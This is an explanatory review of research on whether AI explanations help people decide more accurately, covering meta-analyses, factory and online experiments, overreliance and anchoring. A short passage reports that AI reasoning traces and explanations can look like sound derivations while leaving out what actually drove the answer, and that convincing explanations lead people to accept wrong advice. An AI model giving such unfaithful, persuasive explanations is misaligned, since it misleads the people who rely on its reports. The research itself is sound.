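# Do AI Explanations Help People Decide and Work Better? Accuracy, Checking Time and Mental Effort

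## What is an AI explanation, and what would count as helping?

An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's recommendation that is meant to tell the user why the system made it or why it is right. Research on these explanations, usually called explainable AI, grew because many of the most accurate models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by reading those numbers. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model, and regulators may want them for audits. For people who act on AI advice, the hope is that seeing the reasons for a recommendation helps them judge when to follow it and when to overrule it.

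In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave workers at a Siemens electronics factory 200 product images to judge in 35 minutes. Workers saw each product, a picture of a faultless one, and an AI quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), then approved or rejected the product. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the defect seemed to be. Everyone saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

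*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "AI-advised decision" for a decision in which an AI makes a recommendation about a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice.

### What the user sees

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it affected the model's output. A loan officer might see a bar chart in which a steady income counts towards approval and two missed payments count against it. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the attribution as a list of numbers, one for each word or word fragment, which the interface turns into highlights. Many methods compute the scores by deleting or altering an input and recording how the output changes. In Sun's fact-checking example, the highlights might fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for single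 words cannot show that the "Rodney" in the claim matches the "Rodney" in the evidence, so some methods score pairs of words instead.

A heatmap is a feature attribution for images. It colours the regions that most influenced the output, but the user has to work out what is wrong there, such as a missing or faulty component.

Other explanations use whole cases. Similar examples would show the inspector earlier products for which the model reached the same verdict. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended the loan if the applicant had earned 300 euros more a month. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts these displays by the question a user might have, such as "why?" for attributions and "how to?" for counterfactuals.

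A rationale is an argument for an answer, written by a person or a language model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used highlights for beer and book reviews but switched to rationales for law-school admission questions, because highlights alone may not show that two statements contradict each other.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Users of commercial systems seldom see the raw trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The paper's experiment compared raw traces, summaries of traces, and arguments written after the answer. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

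### What an explanation describes, and how accurately

Most of these displays are local, meaning that they explain one output, such as the score for this circuit board. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, for instance by listing which inputs matter most across all cases. The distinction is not firm, since Fok and Weld count similar examples as local while Haag counts them as global. A person deciding about one board mostly gets local explanations, and nearly all the research on decisions studies those.

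A more consequential distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but inaccurate, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Written explanations raise the same concern. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that reasoning text can read like a logical derivation yet omit factors that shaped the answer, and calls this "plausibility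 without faithfulness".

Neither property is the same as usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the odd highlights would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun accordingly lists utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, as a separate quality that needs its own test.

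### Compared with what?

To say that an explanation helps is to compare it with something, and studies use three different yardsticks. One is a person with no AI at all. Another is a person who sees the recommendation without the explanation, the prediction-only condition. The last is the AI working alone. Invented figures for a factory show how far the verdicts can diverge:

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 200 |
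|---|---|
| Inspector without AI | 140 |
| Inspector with the AI's score | 168 |
| Inspector with the score and a heatmap | 170 |
| AI alone | 180 |

The inspector makes 30 more correct decisions with the AI's score and heatmap than with no aid. The score alone accounts for 28 of them, and the heatmap adds two. Even with both aids, the inspector gets ten more products wrong than the AI does alone.

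Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In one of these studies, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the explained AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately in the same 27 people. They solved visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. A study that compared only the first and last figures would have shown a gain from the explained AI, but the entire gain came from the answer alone.

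Only the prediction-only comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing the team with the AI alone helps decide whether to involve a person at all, and how much that comparison matters depends on the setting. Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if the team adds something. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept that beating the unaided person can be the right aim where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They call that result "augmentation" and use "synergy" only for a team that beats both the person and the AI.

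The two results can point in opposite directions when averaged over many studies. In a later analysis restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects allowed the second comparison. These figures cover AI help in general, with or without explanations.

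### Complementary performance and reliance

Synergy also goes by the name complementary performance: the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error:

L(team) < min { L(human), L(AI) }

In the invented example, the inspector has an error rate of 30%, the AI 10%, and the two together 15%. The team fails the condition because it makes more errors than the AI alone. Fok and Weld also allow a broader version, which a team can meet by using fewer resources to make decisions.

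Some experiments don't collect all the data this test needs. At Siemens, workers with the heatmap did better than the AI alone, averaging 96.3% against 95.6% on a measure that gives equal weight to defective and faultless products. But both groups of workers saw the AI's score, so the experiment has no figure for people without AI to compare them with.

Whether a team beats its AI depends on what the person does with right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that the inspector with the heatmap handles the 200 products as follows, treating each score as advice to approve or reject:

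| | Inspector accepts the advice | Inspector overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (180 products) | Correct acceptance: 162 | Underreliance: 18 |
| AI is wrong (20 products) | Overreliance: 12 | Error recovery: 8 |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that the person replaces with the right answer, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. With more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, so Cohen and colleagues count a recovery only when the final answer is correct.

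No single cell shows complementary performance, because it depends on the total. The team's correct decisions equal the AI's correct decisions, minus the cases of underreliance, plus the recovered errors: 180 − 18 + 8 = 170. So the team beats the AI only if recovered errors outnumber cases of underreliance. This is hard when the AI is accurate, because there are few errors to correct and many correct recommendations to reject by mistake. An inspector who corrected all 20 errors but still rejected 18 correct recommendations would make 182 correct decisions, only two more than the AI.

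The table can also show a change that overall accuracy hides. Suppose that the inspector, with only the score, accepted 159 correct recommendations and recovered 9 errors, for a total of 168 correct decisions. With the heatmap, there were three more correct acceptances but also one more case of overreliance, so the total rose to 170 even though one more AI error got through.

These categories are an imperfect standard of good judgement. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications with identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice counts as correct in one case and as overreliance in the other, although no one could have told the applications apart. They would prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever of the two, their own judgement or the AI's, was more likely to be right given what was known at the time. They also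 show that good reliance does not guarantee good results. An AI might be right only 10% of the time but explain itself so well that users always know when it is right, and so rely on it almost perfectly. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with this AI, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

An inspector who accepts correct advice may have already reached the same verdict, in which case the advice didn't change the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, 20 of which had people decide alone first and then let them revise their decision after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can use this procedure to count the decisions that the advice changed for better or worse, but few workplaces would follow it.

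### Productivity and cognitive load

An explanation takes time to inspect, so its effect on accuracy is only part of what a worker or employer gains or loses. Productivity here means the number of correct decisions per unit of time, or accuracy divided by the time each decision takes. An inspector who needs five seconds per product and is right 84% of the time makes about 10.1 correct decisions a minute. If a heatmap explanation raises accuracy to 85% but lengthens each decision to six seconds, productivity falls by about 16%, to 8.5 correct decisions a minute.

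Senoner and colleagues use "productivity" to mean speed alone, and report that the heatmap did not change it, at 4.88 seconds per image with the heatmap and 5.01 without. Accuracy rose, so productivity measured as correct decisions per minute rose too. Counting correct decisions per minute treats all errors alike, which is a weakness when a missed defect is far more serious than a needless rejection.

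Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. It can rise even when accuracy and speed stay the same, and the worker may be more tired at the end of the shift. The form of an explanation affects this load. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do worse when a display does not match the task, because they must work to convert the information into a usable form. Bansal and colleagues put their highlights directly in the review text so that readers did not have to look back and forth between the text and a separate chart. Many studies measure load by asking participants to rate their own mental demand.

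### Why ratings are not enough

Many studies use the simpler method of asking users whether an explanation helped, with questions about trust, satisfaction, confidence or understanding. Raees and Papangelis object that trust, which is an attitude, can differ from reliance, which is behaviour: a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one because it tends to agree with them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites the long dispute over what trust in AI means as a reason to measure the team's performance instead.

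In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants' confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer. It rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation, but accuracy stopped improving at that step. Palod and colleagues had people judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of them wrong. When participants rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they rated the trace unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were right. A high helpfulness rating is therefore poor evidence of a good decision, although we can't conclude that feeling helped caused the errors, because each group had only 25 people and they gave their ratings after making their judgements.

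The explanations people rate clearest sometimes also lead to the most accurate answers. Cohen and colleagues found this on law-school questions, where explanations by a language model had both the highest clarity ratings and the highest accuracy. On the visual puzzles, people rated a display of the AI's probabilities for each option clearest, but it did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the prediction alone. Clarity ratings alone would not have shown a designer this difference in accuracy.

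## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate on average?

Adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation raises people's accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and perhaps by less. The most broadly based estimate comes from a 2026 meta-analysis by Haag, which statistically pooled the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Each participant worked under only one condition, so practice in one condition could not affect results in another.

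| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation, against AI without | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The two rows come from partly different experiments, so the difference between them only approximates the recommendation's contribution. That difference is still large enough to show that most of the benefit comes from the recommendation and little from the explanation.

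### What an effect of 0.09 means

Both figures are standardised mean differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between individuals. This puts experiments with different tasks on a common scale. Multiplying an effect by a task's standard deviation converts it back to percentage points. In an income-prediction experiment described below, the standard deviation was about 10.6 points, so an effect of 0.09 on that task would be a gain of just under one point, or about two extra correct decisions in 200. An effect of 0.52 would be a gain of five or six points.

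An effect size can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen person with an explanation is more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one. This chance is 50% if explanations make no difference, about 52.5% with an effect of 0.09, and about 64% with an effect of 0.52.

A one-point gain in accuracy could be worthwhile if reading an explanation took no time or effort. But Haag pooled only accuracy and left out decision time, cognitive load and learning. One extra second per decision can outweigh a gain of that size, as in the earlier factory example, and the meta-analysis cannot show how often that happens. It also cannot show whether people who work with explanations become better at the task, because Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after a decision, to help them with later ones.

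### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were failing to report how researchers assigned people to groups and excluding more than a tenth of participants from the analysis. Seventeen experiments had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

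The measured benefit of explanations over the recommendation alone was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The low-risk figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average is probably below 0.09. The bias rating was fairly lenient, since Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was that it had no analysis plan fixed in advance.

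The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was significantly above zero, but this doesn't show that only attributions work, because the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are imprecise enough to be compatible with an effect of 0.11 too.

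### How much the results vary

An average is a poor guide if results vary widely between experiments. Meta-analysts use a statistic called I² to measure the share of this variation that chance differences between samples don't explain. In Haag's comparison of explained AI with no help, I² was 86%, so the benefit of explained AI depends on the task and the system. In the comparison of explained AI with the recommendation alone, I² was 50%, which is moderate.

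Five of the 68 results in the second comparison accounted for most of the inconsistency. When Haag removed them, the average barely changed, to 0.10, and I² fell to 15%. The other 63 results look much as they would if explanations had about the same small effect in every experiment and the results differed only by chance.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, so it shows how far apart the effects lie, which I² does not measure. An earlier meta-analysis of explainable AI, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), reports one. Six of its nine articles supplied the 11 results that compare advice with and without an explanation. The average effect was 0.07, with a 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.30, and the prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10.6 points, the prediction interval runs from a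 loss of six points to a gain of nearly eight.

The two meta-analyses share some of their articles, so the similarity of their estimates, 0.07 and 0.09, is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Both found a small average effect even though they treated confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as a kind of explanation, while some of the AI-only groups in Haag's analysis saw such a score.

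Small samples probably account for part of the wide range. The largest gain in the 2022 analysis, 1.36, came from an experiment on insulin doses with 15 people in the explanation group, and the original researchers had reported no significant difference. Another experiment found a clear benefit when people judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. They were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the recommendation alone.

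### An ordinary null result

The largest loss in the same analysis came from Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Their experiment was otherwise mostly typical of the field. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half read census records and predicted whether each person's income was above a threshold. The other half read records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset and predicted who would reoffend within two years.

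Each half contained three groups of 50 people. One group worked without AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule, called an anchor, listing the facts that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other facts were. An invented example is "married and has a degree, therefore high income". After ten practice cases, everyone judged 50 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The median participant finished in 18 minutes.

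Schemmer and colleagues list these average accuracies for the groups of people, and the last column gives the AI's own accuracy on the cases that people saw:

| Task | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 83.9% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 69.2% |

Alufaisan and colleagues found that people's accuracy was three percentage points higher with an explanation on one task and four points lower on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 200 people who saw AI predictions, 14 were more accurate than the AI, and only four of those 14 had also seen explanations.

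A null result from an experiment of this size does not rule out a small benefit. This experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect and had 50 people in each group. It would have needed about 1,900 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Few experiments on explanations are nearly that large, so the pooled averages are more informative than a count of how many studies found an effect.

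### Evidence from broader reviews

A broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone, pooling 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.64 figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies showing gains over unaided people.

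They then tested whether systems with explanations did better than systems without, and found no significant difference on either measure. They therefore suggested that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide a task between person and machine. This test is less direct than Haag's because it compares results across experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's figure comes from experiments that compared people with and without explanations on the same task.

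*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), the fullest survey of heatmaps, reviewed 68 user studies. Forty-seven of them included a comparison without an explanation. Of these, 26 found that heatmaps helped, 14 found that they hurt and 33 found no effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Müller warns against reading much into them, since a large overall benefit counts the same as a slight benefit in a single condition. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

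The results depended most on the task. Heatmaps helped fairly consistently when people had to find out whether a model had learned something it shouldn't have, such as a coincidental pattern in its training images. In one study, though, people could not always tell from the heatmaps whether the model had relied on the picture or on its caption. Finding such faults is useful to engineers, but it is a different task from deciding a case with the AI's advice. When people had to classify images themselves, heatmaps seldom helped. This was true of everyday objects and of harder material, such as similar bird species, the ages of faces and medical scans. Two studies did report gains in image classification, but they compared heatmaps with random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the image, which are very weak baselines.

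### Lay participants, short tasks and older models

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public doing brief, unfamiliar tasks online. Every experiment in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis recruited participants online. In Müller's review, at least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and only 9% used experts in the subject of the images. The few expert studies in that review offer little support for the idea that experts gain more from heatmaps than laypeople do, for example because they might be better able to tell whether a highlighted area of a medical scan matters. Heatmaps usually did not make medical experts more accurate, and they did not help specialists find mines in sonar images. However, the factory workers at Siemens did better with heatmaps than with quality scores alone.

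The tasks are also short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. An inspector who uses the same system for months has far more chance to learn how useful its explanations are.

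Many of the AI systems are also old. Alufaisan and colleagues used a small neural network for one task and an even simpler classifier for the other, and neither could write an explanation in ordinary language. Three of the same researchers later ran a similar experiment with a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted either people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive written explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

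That result weakens the objection about old models but doesn't rule it out. Each display had only 80 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two points. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. But Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models, compared the predictions and the texts, and concluded that repeating the experiment would probably not produce very different results.

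*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, did find a gain. It measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed an AI's advice when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. The AI used several types of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for the different types of data. These gains are larger than the pooled average but still small.

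### Can a small average hide real gains?

Defenders of explanations reply that explanations can have large effects even when the average effect is near zero. If they raise accuracy by five points in some tasks and lower it by five in as many others, the average effect is zero, but a designer who knows where they help can use them only in those tasks. Gains and losses can also cancel out within one experiment. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

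The overall average in Vaccaro and colleagues' results combines tasks where people and AI together did better than either alone with tasks where they did worse than the AI alone. Where people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one of their examples, two tasks used the same interface and the AI was 73% accurate on both. With the AI, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% in sorting pictures of birds, and from 55% to 69% in spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still lower than the AI's. These figures are for AI help in general, but the effect of explanations could depend on the task in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that it might depend on the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

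Müller's review offers more direct support, finding that heatmaps consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. People saw the heatmaps during training, as part of the feedback on their answers, and were more accurate in a later test. Haag's selection rules exclude this kind of training, so the average of 0.09 doesn't include it. A study of experienced chess players found that one type of heatmap helped them choose moves, while two others made their choices worse. Müller's explanation is that heatmaps show where something is, so they help when people need to know its location. They don't help with estimating a person's age, because people can already see the wrinkles but don't know how many years they add.

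Haag makes a related argument from cognitive fit theory. A counterfactual explanation may suit someone exploring how a system behaves but be useless to someone who has to classify cases quickly. If so, comparing types of explanation across all tasks would show no difference, even though the choice matters in each task.

The argument is plausible, but the pooled data give it limited support. Removing five of the 68 results eliminated most of the disagreement between studies, which should not have happened if large gains and losses were common. The strong effects in either direction look like exceptions, and some may be flukes of small samples. It is also easy to say after an experiment that the explanation did or did not fit the task, but the idea can guide designers only if someone predicts the fit beforehand and then tests the prediction. Haag could not check several other likely influences,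 including the AI's accuracy and people's knowledge of AI, because most studies either did not report them or varied them too little.

Berger and colleagues argued in advance that people need to find out whether they were right, because otherwise they can't learn when an explanation signals a reliable recommendation. They compared studies that gave this feedback with studies that did not, measuring each human-AI team against the better of the person and the AI alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than that benchmark by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams given both did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

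This is a correlation between studies. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none randomly assigned which participants received it. The analysis also doesn't compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. Two experiments, one by Alufaisan and colleagues and one by Marusich and colleagues, did make this comparison and told people after every decision whether they had been right. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. A single session of 20 or 50 decisions may be too short for people to learn how useful the explanations are, and only three of the ten papers with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

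## Why do explanations make people accept wrong advice as well as right?

Explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. People then accept more correct recommendations and more wrong ones. The gains and losses can cancel out, which is one reason the average effect on accuracy is so small.

### How gains and losses cancel

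Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 of them. People who see only the recommendation accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. An explanation raises these figures to 90% and 70%.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 85% of 80 = 68 | 50% of 20 = 10 | 78 |
| With an explanation | 90% of 80 = 72 | 30% of 20 = 6 | 78 |

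The explanation leads people to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. Their number of correct decisions stays at 78, two fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation.

If the AI is right in a share p of the cases, the general rule for yes-or-no decisions is:

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

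In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so acceptance of wrong advice has to rise four times as much to cancel the gain from accepting more right advice. If acceptance of both had risen by five points, accuracy would have risen by three points, even though people would have been no better at spotting errors. A gain in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an explanation improved anyone's judgement.

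The gain reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* seems to be of this kind. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. People gained by agreeing with the AI more often, and would have gained more by always agreeing, because that would have made them right about 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the most accurate group.

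### When the AI is no better than its users

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them follow its advice more often will look like a success. This applies to the earlier successful studies that Bansal and colleagues collected, in which the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. Such studies can't show whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, because people would have done best by following the AI every time.

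The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which always following the AI would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions right. The researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind and 20 logic questions so that the AI's accuracy was similar, at 84%, 84% and 65%. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI every time.

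About 100 people worked under each condition. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, which is a more demanding comparison than a recommendation alone because a low score already warns of a possible error. The other groups also saw one of these explanations:

- Reasons for the recommended answer only. In the reviews, these were highlights on the words that most supported it.
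- Reasons for the AI's top two answers, with highlights in two colours.
- An adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the recommended answer when the AI was confident and for the top two when it was less sure.

In the review tasks, some people saw adaptive explanations with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote all the explanations, including an argument for each wrong option.

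Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews and logic questions, giving people reasons for the AI's recommended answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall results don't show. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging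 book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for logic questions.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but did not improve their accuracy. This is probably because most of the AI's low-confidence recommendations were still right. Of the 25 reviews in each task for which the AI was less sure, it was right about 18 and wrong about seven, so an argument for the other side cast doubt on good advice more than twice as often as on bad. Once people doubted the AI, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

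The hand-picked phrases were no more effective, but for beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence score. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be informative, not just convincing, because a convincing case for a wrong answer leads people to accept it.

### Four possible causes

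People may assume that a system that explains its advice is competent. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants saw two additional verdicts on each price, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no indication of whether the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed. Across all the cars, people who saw the extra verdicts rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not.

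Anchoring is another possible cause. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes it as starting from the AI's answer and adjusting too little, because adjusting takes effort and people stop at the first plausible answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who revised their estimates after seeing an AI's gave the AI's figure about as much weight as their own, and it influenced them more under time pressure. This weight alone does not prove a bias, since moving towards good advice is sensible. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared a system that recommends an answer with one that helps people test their own hypotheses. The 290 participants were equally accurate with both, but needed less evidence to reach a judgement when they saw a recommendation. This effect was as strong in experts as in novices.

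People can anchor on an AI's answer without any explanation, so anchoring accounts for the extra errors only if the explanation strengthens the anchor. Highlights might strengthen it because they appear on the text the person has to judge. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging reviews saw highlights in the text and more often started from the AI's answer. People answering logic questions saw the AI's advice in a separate panel and more often described using it to check an answer they had already reached. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in the kind of explanation, so the layout may not be the reason.

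People may also accept advice because it confirms their own hunch. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that pathologists gave more weight to an AI's wrong estimate when it was close to their own mistaken one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which mental-health professionals and students were more likely to accept an AI's advice on a patient when it matched the diagnosis they had already made. An explanation could strengthen this effect by giving people arguments for what they already believe.

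The last possible reason is shallow reading, in which people glance at the explanation, find nothing obviously wrong and move on. Some researchers regard this as a choice about how much effort a decision is worth. In an eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The researchers interpreted this as reading the explanation in place of independent checking, although people did not accept the AI's proposals significantly more often. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that in fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more, while those who distrusted it tended to check the underlying evidence. The people who read explanations most may therefore often be those already inclined to agree with the AI.

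### What people do with different explanations

If only the presence of an explanation mattered, any two explanations of the same advice should have the same effect. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five of the 102 participants saw explanations. In one half of the session, these were lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and in the other half they were photographs of four meals it classed as similar.

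Explanations of either kind raised people's trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, which fits the idea that people take them as a sign of competence. But the two kinds had different effects on errors:

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
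| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |

People accepted about half of the wrong advice when they saw ingredient lists, but only 37% when they saw similar meals. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could notice by comparing the photographs. Yet people trusted and preferred the lists. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong and people did slightly better with the lists when it was right.

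The preference reversed when people had to study the explanations. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, a common test of whether an explanation is understandable. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real decision. In this task, 62% preferred the similar meals, and people rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. The researchers suspect that people making real decisions avoided the effort of checking the lists and accepted the advice. They did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations, but the reversal suggests that people use an explanation differently when they can complete the task without it.

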